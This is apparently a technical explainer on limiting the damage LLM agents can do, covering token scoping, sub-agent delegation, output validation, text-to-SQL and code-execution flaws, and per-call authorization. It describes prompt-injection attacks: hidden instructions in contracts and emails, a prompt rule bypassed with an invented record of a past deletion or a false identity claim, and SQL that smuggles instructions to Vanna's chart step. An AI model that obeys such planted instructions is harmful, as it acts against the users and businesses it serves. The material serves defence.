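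Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of what followed. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker queried customers' Salesforce systems for accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from a separate Drift email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen's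 count of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

This was credential theft rather than a model failure. The problem was that one company's cloud environment contained working credentials for hundreds of others, and a chatbot that never made a mistake would have lost the same tokens. None of these accounts describes anyone manipulating Drift's model, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to catch.

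Larry Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope writes that the tokens carried broad access that customers rarely reviewed. The attacker's queries fit that description. A sales chatbot may need to create sales contacts, but most customers' chatbots probably don't need to export thousands of support cases. Kovalsky also claims that nobody had to breach Drift itself, which conflicts with Salesloft's finding that the attacker entered Drift's cloud environment. SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft blames the compromised GitHub account rather than a weakness in Drift.

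The published accounts don't give the tokens' lifetimes, but the attacker had working access for at least ten days, until Salesloft and Salesforce intervened. Access tokens that expired every hour would have made little difference if usable refresh tokens were stored beside them. DPoP would have helped only if the private keys were somewhere the attacker couldn't reach. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss even with both kinds of token stolen, and customers could have benefited without knowing anything about Salesloft's GitHub account.

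### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

Suppose Priya now asks the assistant to compare C-204 with last year's contract, C-117, and email her a summary. The assistant passes the comparison to a sub-agent. Part of C-117 is in German, so the sub-agent uses an outside translation service. Let $A_k$ be the authority of the holder at step $k$ of this chain, $N(t_k)$ what that holder's task needs and $e_k$ the time when its authority expires. Authority shrinks properly if

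$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cap N(t_{k+1}) \quad \text{and} \quad e_{k+1} \le e_k.$$

| Holder | May read | May send or change | Authority expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1,200 documents | Edit 200 documents, email anyone | When she leaves the job |
| Office assistant | The supplier's 6 contracts | Email Priya | 15:00 |
| Comparison sub-agent | C-204 and C-117 | Nothing | 14:20 |
| Translation service | Nothing in the store | Nothing | Has no token |

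The translation service receives the German passages as text, so it needs no access to the store. If the sub-agent had inherited all of Priya's authority, the instruction hidden in C-204 could have led it to email her team's salary reviews to the supplier. With only the authority listed in the table, it can read two contracts but can't send anything.

The sub-agent can still produce a false comparison. Its answer may also pass the hidden instruction on to the assistant, which has more authority than the sub-agent. The assistant might then open the other four contracts, but it could email them only to Priya. The limits also fail if a sub-agent can get a more powerful agent to do what the sub-agent cannot, as happened in ServiceNow.

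Scott also argues that an agent should not hand over all its permissions when it delegates a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry. They would also forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to start an unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. An investigator could use that record to trace the sub-agent's access back to Priya's request.

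A token can hold part of this record, because one `act` entry can contain another. Under the token exchange standard, however, the nested entries for earlier agents are only informational, and the service bases its decision on the current agent and the token's other contents. Listing the whole chain therefore doesn't reduce authority, so the authorization server must not issue the sub-agent a wider scope than the assistant had.

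An agent can also gain authority from outside the chain. If C-117 contains a password for the supplier's ordering site, the sub-agent gains access that isn't listed in the table, much as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in a file. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* proposes a separate check for when an authorized call returns a resource or identity whose authority the system has not yet considered.

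### How MiniScope derives a task's permissions

Someone has to work out $N(t)$ for each task. MiniScope, the system by Zhu and colleagues, does this for services that use OAuth:

1. Before any task begins, it collects from each service's public documentation which scopes permit which methods. A method is a single operation that the service offers to other software, such as deleting an email. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader.
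2. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of tool calls.
3. A solver finds the lowest-cost set of scopes that permits the plan, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any that are new. The user can allow a scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
4. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the permissions for that session and attaches the user's real credential to permitted calls, so the agent never holds the credential.

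The solver treats step 3 as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. For each scope $v$, let $x_v$ be 1 if the solver selects it and 0 otherwise, and let $c_v$ be its cost. Let $V_i$ be the set of scopes that permit call $i$. The solver minimizes

$$\sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in V_i} x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every call } i.$$

Zhu and colleagues give each scope a penalty based on the number of methods it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the lowest total. Suppose scope A permits three methods, including the one for the first call, scope B permits four, including the one for the second, and scope C permits five, including both. Choosing separately gives A and B, with a total penalty of 7, but C alone covers both calls with a penalty of 5. Such choices are common in practice, and 24 of Google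 Calendar's 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests that a language model wrote. They compared its solver with language models that chose the scopes themselves. Commercial models found the solver's optimum in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. In requests that involved several services, Qwen3-30B's choices permitted on average 2.19 times as many methods as the solver's, while GPT-5's permitted 1.12 times as many. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. Using GPT-5 to choose the scopes cost an estimated $0.063 more per request and, for requests across several services, could take longer than the task.

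The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than their tools needed:

| Connector | Methods permitted by the requested scopes | Methods permitted by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

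ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete items, although the interface advertised only reading. These findings date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. They are probably the most useful findings because they concern products people were using rather than synthetic requests.

MiniScope measures a scope's privilege by counting the methods it permits, which is crude. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading only public events permits more methods than the general scope for reading events, so MiniScope ranks the public-only scope as broader, though its name suggests that it opens less of the user's data. A solver using this measure could pick the scope that exposes more private events. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure, but someone would then have to decide how many read methods are as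 bad as one delete. The comparison with language models depends on the same measure, since a choice is classed as over-privileged whenever it scores higher than the solver's.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises the problem that "least privilege" doesn't determine which set of permissions to choose when two sets permit the same plan and neither contains the other. MiniScope's study does not discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. Google's catalogue of 517 programming interfaces lists the scopes that authorize each method. Any one of them is enough, and the developer chooses which to use. Microsoft publishes a similar table for its Graph service and also assigns almost every permission a privilege level, which could help developers choose between such sets.

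MiniScope blocks calls outside the granted scopes, but it does not stop misuse within them. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the email. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user for wider access, which the user can refuse. But if the session already has permission to delete emails, MiniScope allows the deletion. Permission to send one Slack message usually allows messages to anyone in the workspace. The system also relies on the user to judge each request correctly, and it doesn't yet cover sub-agents.

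### Should an agent hold its user's permissions?

OWASP's entry on excessive agency recommends running extensions in the user's context with the minimum privileges necessary. If the shop's order lookup ran with the customer's own authority, the database could deny access to order 4472.

Some security officials want to trust agents less than their users. Scott argues that an agent should not automatically receive an employee's access, even to information that the employee may see, because it may complete a task in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", as MeriTalk (2026) reports. He considers today's models too immature for that unless an agency has strong risk management and network protection.

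The disagreement is narrow, because OWASP's "minimum" already rules out giving the assistant all 1,200 of Priya's documents for a task that needs one. It matters when a user has a powerful permission and the task appears to call for it. OWASP's advice would then let an administrator's agent use administrative rights, which a separate ceiling on the agent's permissions would prevent. The ServiceNow demonstration, in which the agents had an administrator's rights, supports the case for a ceiling.

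A ceiling has drawbacks too. Someone has to set one for every agent, and employees whose assistant keeps refusing legitimate work may give it their passwords instead. Rojas's reason would also weaken as models mature, whereas Scott's might get stronger, since a more capable agent can presumably find more unanticipated routes. It would be best to give Priya's assistant only the access that both her rights and its own ceiling allow. Her rights would keep it out of documents she can't open, and the ceiling would keep it out of her salary reviews.

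Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar combination for companies. Each role has a maximum set of permissions, a classifier selects from that set for the current task, and company policy forbids certain combinations. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is not in its context, however it reasons. That is true only if the agent cannot find the credential elsewhere, so a company also has to keep tokens out of the files its agents can read.

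### NIST's work on agent identity

No official US guide yet explains how to build all this. NIST's cybersecurity centre began work on one in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper is open for comments until 2 April and is not a standard. The planned project covers how to identify agents, authorize them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions and track where their inputs came from.

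Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is the problem of harmless permissions combining into a harmful one. The technologies under consideration, most of which already exist, include MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE (which gives running software a cryptographic identity) and SCIM (which creates and removes accounts across systems). The paper limits the initial work to agents inside organizations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so a shop's public chatbot would be at best a borderline case.

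The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles based partly on them in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles favour a separate agent identity over both a shared service account and a borrowed user login. They also extend NIST's work to consumer uses.

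The tenets are a blueprint, not a draft of the promised practice guide. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in company and consumer settings before publishing the guide.

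## Checking the model's output before a backend acts on it

A narrow credential limits what a call can do, but the backend still has to interpret the call's contents. The shop's reply extension may hold a token that can only post chat messages, but a message could still contain a script that runs in the customer's browser. Output validation addresses this by having ordinary software check the model's output before another program uses it.

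### From raw text to a checked call

Suppose the support chatbot has a tool for returns. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the model produces these arguments:

```json
{ "item": "blue kettle", "quantity": 1, "reason": "damaged" }
```

The extension checks the model's output against a schema. It should do this even if the host program has already done so, since an attacker with a stolen token can bypass the host program.

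```json
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "item":     { "type": "string", "maxLength": 80 },
    "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5 },
    "reason":   { "enum": ["damaged", "wrong item", "changed mind"] } },
  "required": ["item", "quantity", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

The first step is to parse the output. A parser for JSON, the text format used here, either returns a structure with named fields or fails. If it fails, the software sends the model an error message and doesn't guess the intended call. The parser must never run any part of the text. Parsing can also introduce vulnerabilities. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 flaw in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running models. Later steps should use the parsed structure and discard the original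 text, because two parsers can interpret the same text differently. If `quantity` appears twice, one may keep the first value and the other the last, so the extension could check one number and the backend act on the other.

Next, the extension rejects any field that the schema doesn't name. Without the schema's last line, extra fields would pass. Suppose the model adds `"refund_now": true`, and the returns system has a field of that name for staff. An extension that copies every field into the return record would pay the refund before anyone had seen the kettle. The extension could silently drop the extra field, but rejecting the call gives the model a chance to correct it and leaves the shop a log entry to investigate.

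The extension then checks types and ranges. A quantity of −1 passes the type check because it is a whole number, but a backend that multiplies it by the price might charge the customer instead of refunding them. The upper limit of five is a business decision, and a customer who wants a refund for six broken kettles will have to write to the staff.

"Blue kettle" is still only the model's wording, so the extension has to match it to a permitted item. It searches the items delivered to this customer and replaces the name with the matching item's internal number. If two kettles match, the customer chooses. File names should be handled similarly. If the chatbot sends out product manuals, the model should pick a manual from a list and fixed code should look up its location. If the model has to supply a path, the software should work out the full location before checking that it is in the permitted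 folder, because a path can start in that folder and then lead out of it.

Finally, the software encodes each value for its destination, so that the receiving program treats it as data.

| Destination | How data can become an instruction | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| HTML page | `<` opens a tag | Write it as `&lt;` |
| SQL query | A quotation mark ends the value early | Send the value separately, as a parameter |
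| File path | `../` leads to the parent folder | Resolve the full path, then check the folder |
| Shell command | `;` starts a second command | Start the program directly with a list of arguments |

OWASP recommends choosing the encoding by where the output will be used. HTML encoding turns `<` into `&lt;`, which doesn't protect a shell and shows up as raw code in a plain-text email. The shop should therefore store the original value and encode it at each point of use. Running a program without a shell still leaves a risk, because many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option.

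### A chat reply is text to display

The shop's accidental shutdown was possible because the extension looked for a function name in the chatbot's output. The repair is for the host program to choose the function itself and put the model's entire answer into one argument:

```python
send_reply(chat=session.chat_id, text=model_output)
```

If the model now produces the maintenance call, the customer sees an odd line of code in the chat and the shop stays open, because the extension never searches `text` for a command. This is safer than filtering replies for `start_maintenance`, since a filter has to recognize every form a dangerous reply could take.

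The customer's browser can still run code contained in the model's reply. A web page can insert text through a property called `textContent`, which displays `<b>` as three characters, or through `innerHTML`, which treats it as formatting and can let a script run. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration of this fault in DeepSeek's chat interface. The attacker's message asked the model to decode an encoded string. The interface rendered the result as HTML, and a script in it could read the user's session data. A filter on incoming messages would have received the script only in encoded form, so the check was needed when the interface displayed the reply.

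If the shop saves its chats and staff read them on an administration page, a script in a reply could do nothing on the customer's page but run on the administration page with a staff member's rights. Both pages therefore have to encode the text.

A shop that wants bold text and links in its replies can have fixed code convert only that formatting and refuse links to other sites. OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where a page may load scripts and other content from. The policy is a second barrier in case a developer forgets to encode the text on one page.

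Templates can fail in a similar way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that used a model's response as a template for Jinja2, a program that fills in templates for web pages and other documents. Jinja2 evaluated any expressions in the response, including ones that could run commands on the server. If the application had used a fixed template with a slot for the response, Jinja2 would have inserted the same characters as text.

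### A question that becomes an SQL query

Databases offer the same choice between a fixed command with slots and a command that the model writes. Suppose customer 311 asks which of their orders over $50 arrived late. If the shop expected this question, a developer can write the query in advance:

```sql
SELECT id, total FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND total > $2
  AND delivered_on > promised_on;
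```

In this parameterized query, the login session supplies 311 for `$1` and the model supplies 50 for `$2`. The database receives the command and the values separately, so a value cannot change the command. If the model supplies SQL instead of 50, the database rejects it because it isn't a number.

Customers ask more kinds of questions than developers can anticipate, so some products have the model write the whole query. This is called text-to-SQL:

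```sql
SELECT id, total FROM orders
WHERE total > 50 AND delivered_on > promised_on;
```

The query is valid, but it returns every customer's late orders. Parameterized queries can't prevent this because they protect a fixed command, and here the model writes the command itself. OWASP recommends them for all database operations that involve model output, but that advice doesn't cover one of its own scenarios, in which a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table and the model writes it.

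A query that the model writes whole needs other protection:

1. A parser for the database's own dialect of SQL turns the query into a tree, and the software rejects anything except a single complete statement. Searching for forbidden words is a poor substitute. A search for "delete" blocks a question about a mug with a Delete key on it, and misses `TRUNCATE`, which also empties a table.
2. The software compares the whole tree with a list of permitted statements, tables and functions. For this chatbot, the list might allow only `SELECT`, the `orders` table and a few functions for sums and dates. Looking at the first word isn't enough, because PostgreSQL, a widely used database, accepts a `DELETE` inside a query whose main statement is a `SELECT`.
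3. The software replaces each mention of the table with the rows that this customer may see.
4. The database runs the result under a read-only role and stops it after a few seconds. The role blocks any write that the parser missed, and the time limit prevents a valid but enormous query from slowing the shop down.

Functions belong on the list because a `SELECT` can do more than read tables. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-5753* (2024), remote users could use functions such as `pg_read_file` to read files on a server running version 0.3.4 of Vanna, a text-to-SQL library.

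After the third step, the customer's query looks like this:

```sql
SELECT id, total FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 311
) AS orders
WHERE total > 50 AND delivered_on > promised_on;
```

The model's mistake no longer matters, because the outer query can only select from customer 311's orders. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's undated guidance is stricter. It advises against executing model-written SQL directly and recommends strict query builders where possible. With a query builder, the model chooses a table, filters and a sort order, and fixed code turns them into SQL. The shop couldn't answer questions that can't be expressed this way, but it would have much less to check.

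### Rules in the prompt and rules in the database

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested how well it works to tell a model which queries it may write instead of checking its output. They built a job advertisement site with a chatbot based on LangChain, a library that connects models to other software, and gave the chatbot's database account every permission. They then ran seven attacks on GPT-3.5, 30 times each. The table shows the success rates for a version of the chatbot that runs one query per question and a version that can run several, and lists the defences that later stopped each attack.

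| Attack | One query | Several queries | Stopped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Database role |
| Change a user's record | 100% | 100% | Database role |
| Read the whole user table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Delete a table despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Database role |
| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
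| Falsify an answer with text planted in an advertisement | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Change a user's email address with planted text | Not possible | 100% | Database role, second model |

Query rewriting produced the nested query in the shop example. Preloading puts the user's own data into the prompt at the start, so the chatbot doesn't need to query for it.

The rule against deleting tables stopped a simple request to ignore it, but a longer message that included an invented record of the same deletion succeeding earlier got past it every time. A developer who tested only the simple request would have concluded that the rule worked. The rule about other users' data failed when the attacker merely claimed to be the other user.

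Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models. Five of the seven models were reliable enough to run both versions of the chatbot, and every attack except the change of email address worked on all five. The email attack failed on GPT-4 and worked only partly on PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which changed the address but then exposed the attack in their answers or got stuck in a loop. All these models are now far out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from the success rates. The results for the database role don't depend on the model.

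Pedro and colleagues also tested the attacks and defences on a bookshop application with about two million reviews. Rewriting a query took 1.87 milliseconds on average, so speed is not a good reason to skip the rewriting.

### When software runs the output as code

Python is a larger language than SQL, and several early products gave the model's output directly to a Python interpreter. LangChain's LLMMathChain, which was meant to answer math questions written in ordinary language, had the model translate each question into Python and then executed the result. According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the developers had relied on the prompt to keep the model to mathematics. A user could ask the model to repeat other code, and the chain would run it on the server.

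A third party reported the flaw publicly on 30 January 2023. NVIDIA had found it independently and, at the end of March, requested an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws because LangChain had not yet fixed the problem. The entry, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA reports that version 0.0.141 stopped the exploit it had found, and that LangChain later removed this chain and two other vulnerable ones from its core library. A calculator needs only numbers, operators and a few functions, so a parser that accepts nothing else could have checked the model's expression completely.

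Vanna had a similar flaw in a less obvious place, its charting step. The library turns a question into SQL, runs the query and charts the results. According to JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), it produced the charts by sending the model a second prompt, containing the user's question and the SQL, and executing the Python code the model returned. Vanna first passed the code through a function with "sanitize" in its name, but JFrog's researchers still got the server to list its files.

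They first had to get past the SQL step, which failed unless the model wrote a valid query. They asked for a `SELECT` that returned a piece of text containing instructions for the chart step. A parser, a list of permitted statements and a read-only role would probably all have accepted this query, because it did nothing to the database. Each later use of a model's output needs its own check, even when an earlier step has approved the same text.

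NVD's *CVE-2024-5565 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that charts were on by default. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide that, according to Wiz's *CVE-2024-5565*, advises developers to turn charts off when questions come from outside, or to run the application in a sandbox. Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package* (2024) recorded the same flaw under another number and listed no fixed version, so at that time developers had to protect their own applications. They could also have avoided generated code by having the model output only a chart type and the names of two columns. A schema can check all three values, and fixed code can then draw the chart.

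*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) found that such flaws were common in the frameworks of the time. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's computer. The team's tool, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for paths from a function that developers call to one that executes code. It found 51 such paths in 11 frameworks. From these, the team confirmed 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. Thirteen received CVE numbers, including one for a flaw in Vanna that the team found independently of JFrog.

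The researchers then tested 51 applications that looked likely to be affected. LLMSmith first checked whether an application had executed code or the model had made up the result. It then tried to run system commands, reach the internet and install a program that gave the tester control. Sixteen applications allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. The researchers could take full control of the server in 14 cases, and in four of those they could become its administrator.

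Liu and colleagues chose applications that seemed vulnerable, so their figure of one third is not a rate for the whole market. The 34 failed attacks aren't good evidence of strong defences, because in about 23 of them the application malfunctioned or did not execute code at all.

Some frameworks checked the model's code before running it. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables of data, restricted the keywords and functions that generated code could use, but Liu and colleagues bypassed these restrictions with ordinary Python features. They also bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex, another framework, through a third-party library. Python offers so many ways to do the same thing that nobody can list all the dangerous ones. If a product needs to run arbitrary code, as a coding agent does, the developer has to rely on isolation.

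### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Three years after LLMMathChain, most recorded flaws in this kind of software have little to do with the model. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components for AI, and five researchers examined how an attacker would exploit each one. They found 41 in which the model itself had to take part:

| What happened to the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
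|---|---|
| Software ran it as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 |
| A database ran it as a query | 7 |
| It selected a tool or supplied arguments for a privileged action | 7 |
| A page or interface displayed it unsafely | 4 |
| A parser or dispatcher handled it unsafely | 3 |

One of the 41 is a 2025 flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents. The model could place a malicious expression in one field of a query plan, and Langroid evaluated it with a function that could run commands. Liu and colleagues had already reported code execution in a different part of Langroid, but repairing that part did not stop the framework from evaluating unsafe model output elsewhere.

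About half of the 41 vulnerabilities were rated critical. The sample is small and comes from projects for which researchers can earn bounties, so the share may differ elsewhere. Still, a high share would make sense, since most of these flaws let an attacker run code or queries.

These vulnerabilities also seem hard to repair well. Ma and colleagues gave them to 20 combinations of repair agents and models. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. This is a common problem with validation, because it is easy to block an attack by blocking the feature, as the shop would if it rejected every text-to-SQL query.

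*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports similar causes in 295 GitHub security advisories. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 advisories, and no weakness specific to language models emerged. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian agree that the model usually passes an attack on to a flaw that already exists. This helps developers, because parsers, parameters and encoding are well understood.

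The choice of model still affects how often an attack gets through. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application whose model could make a server send web requests, and ran five attack scenarios on seven models. The models differed substantially in how easily an attacker could direct those requests to destinations that should be off limits. A team that tests its application with one model, finds no problem and later switches to a cheaper model may therefore expose a flaw that was already in the application.

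### A second model as judge

Schemas and parsers cannot validate meaning. If the chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop doesn't offer, `send_reply` receives short, properly encoded text that passes every check. A second model could compare the reply with the refund policy and reject it.

Pedro and colleagues' results support using both methods. Only their second model stopped the planted text that falsified the chatbot's answer, because the SQL in that attack was harmless. But this guard checked the database's results before the first model received them, so it could not have stopped a harmful query from running. It took 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question, roughly 200 times as long as rewriting a query. Its instructions included examples of possible attacks. Pedro and colleagues describe it as a partial defence because the right text could mislead it too. They give no rate for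 missed attacks or false alarms.

False alarms matter as much as misses. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) tested eight models as code reviewers on 228 examples. All eight had high false-positive rates and flagged patched code as vulnerable. Changes as small as different spacing or a new function name could also cause errors in their reasoning. These results come from 2023 models reviewing code, so they don't give an error rate for a current model checking tool calls.

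A developer can still calculate what a given rate would mean. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are bad, $r$ the share of bad outputs that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged outputs that are really bad is

$$\frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,f}.$$

The shop has 10,000 runs a month, ten of which produce bad outputs. Suppose the judge flags 95% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. It will flag nine or ten bad outputs and about 200 good ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 will be correct. If the shop blocks everything the judge flags, it will turn away about 200 customers a month. If staff review the flags, they will soon get used to approving flagged outputs.

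The shop can measure $f$ by running the judge on old conversations that caused no trouble. Measuring $r$ is harder. Even if the judge caught all 200 attacks in a test, the true miss rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Fixed rules can also have errors, as PandasAI's restrictions did. But a developer can read a rule and test its boundaries, and no wording in a customer's message will change how it treats a quantity of −1. So the schema and parser should check each call first, and the judge should be able only to reject calls that pass those checks. If the judge could also approve a call that the schema had rejected, an attacker would need to mislead only the judge.

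### Valid calls that should not go ahead

Suppose a staff member who may accept returns of up to $100 uses the returns tool for a kettle that cost $140. Like the request for order 4472, this call is well formed, and the schema doesn't record what this person may approve. A developer could add a price limit to the schema, but managers have a different limit, and these limits may change.

An authorized call can still be wrong. If a customer asks to return a toaster but the model names a kettle the customer also bought, the name resolves to a permitted object that the customer is entitled to return. In text-to-SQL, the model might write a query that counts cancelled orders as late. The query would pass the parser and read only the customer's own rows, but give the wrong answer. The customer might notice the kettle if the chatbot shows the item before filing the return, but will probably have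 no reason to doubt the number of late orders.

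## Authorizing each call outside the model

To stop the $140 return, the shop needs software that checks the call against the staff member's limit and can block it before the returns system acts. In NIST's terms, a policy enforcement point holds the call while a policy decision point decides whether to allow it.

### Intercepting a call

Suppose customer 311 asks the support chatbot for a $40 refund on order 4471, and the model produces a call to a tool named `issue_refund`.

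1. The host program holds the call. Several agent frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, have a hook for this purpose, a place where developers can insert code that runs before every tool call.
2. The enforcement point gathers the facts that the decision needs:

```json
{ "user":    "customer-311",
  "agent":   "support-chatbot",
  "tool":    "issue_refund",
  "args":    { "order_id": "4471", "amount": 40 },
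  "history": { "refunded_last_30_days": 0,
               "has_read": ["order 4471", "product reviews"] } }
```

3. The decision point applies the policy to these facts and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate".
4. The enforcement point runs the tool, returns an error with a reason, or keeps the call waiting for a person. It logs the decision in every case.

Only the tool name and the arguments come from the model. The customer's number comes from the login session, and the history comes from the shop's records.

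The check uses the history because the same call can be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a token for the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary until the agent has read a confidential document. A check based only on the token and the channel will give the same result before and after. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes a similar point with two graphs, one recording who passed authority to whom and the other recording where each piece of text came from. The chatbot may have the authority to issue a refund, but the call should not go ahead if a product review prompted it.

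*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a specification for authorizing tool calls, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, capabilities and limits. A call is denied if the passport is inactive or doesn't list the capability, if no policy exists for that capability, or if the call breaks a rule. Otherwise, the call is escalated if the passport requires approval and allowed if it doesn't. The call also fails if the authorization service is down. The published implementation doesn't yet support escalation.

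Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision. It also paid people to attack a test system. They got past the model in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. These are the company's own figures, and they mean little without a count of the legitimate requests that still went through.

A hook in the host program also misses any call that bypasses the program, such as a request sent straight to the backend with a stray token like the one in the PocketOS case. An enforcement point in front of the backend would catch such a call, but the backend usually has less information about the conversation than the host program does. The shop can put the ownership check in front of the order database and have the host program check what the agent has read.

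### Why a cached permission is unsafe

Developers may cache authorization decisions to avoid the delay of checking every call, but an attacker can exploit the cached decisions. The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives an example in which an organization sets up an agent to sort support tickets and look up customer accounts. The organization adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing it thoroughly and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent keeps using its cached decisions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check on each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organization has not separated its agents properly.

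The decision at start-up settled whether the agent could use the account functions at all. It came before anyone had opened a ticket, so it could not have depended on whose account the agent would change. The component's trustworthiness also changed afterward.

Checking every call helps only if the rule is narrower than it was at start-up and uses facts about the request, such as whether the account belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. The guidance recommends central policy decision points for each action, which at least gives an organization one place to put such a rule.

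Caching also delays the effect of any change. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls a minute and caches authorization decisions for eight hours. If staff withdraw a permission just after start-up, the agent can still make 9,600 calls. The shop can safely cache the text of a policy for a short time, but it should look up ownership and refund totals for each call.

### Working through a refund rule

The shop starts from a policy that denies everything and adds one exception:

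```text
default: deny

allow issue_refund when
    order.customer == session.customer
    and 0 < amount <= 50
```

The decision point looks up `order.customer` in the order database. Order 4471 belongs to customer 311 and order 4472 to someone else.

| Call in customer 311's session | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 4471 | Allow | Own order, under the limit |
| Refund $40 on order 4472 | Deny | Another customer's order |
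| Refund $60 on order 4471 | Deny | Over the limit |
| Close an account | Deny | No rule allows it |
| Refund $40 on order 4471, six times | Allow all six | Each call meets the rule |

The six refunds come to $240. Nothing is wrong with any of them taken singly, and a manipulated model could make the calls within a minute. The shop therefore needs a limit on the total as well. Let $a$ be the requested amount and $R$ the sum already refunded to this customer in the past 30 days. If the shop sets the total at $100, the decision point allows a refund on the customer's own order only if

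$$0 < a \le 50 \quad \text{and} \quad R + a \le 100.$$

The first two refunds pass and bring $R$ to $80. The third would bring it to $120, so the decision point denies it or escalates it to a staff member.

The limit on the total is harder to enforce than the limit on one call. The total has to cover all of a customer's sessions and agents, or an attacker can reset it by opening a new chat. Simultaneous calls can also get past the limit. If the total $R$ is $40 and two calls for $40 arrive together, each may read $40, compute a new total of $80 and pass, and the customer ends up with $120. To prevent this, the decision point has to reserve the money before it allows the call. Both versions of the rule also allow a $40 refund on an order that cost $30, so the shop should also limit refunds to the price paid.

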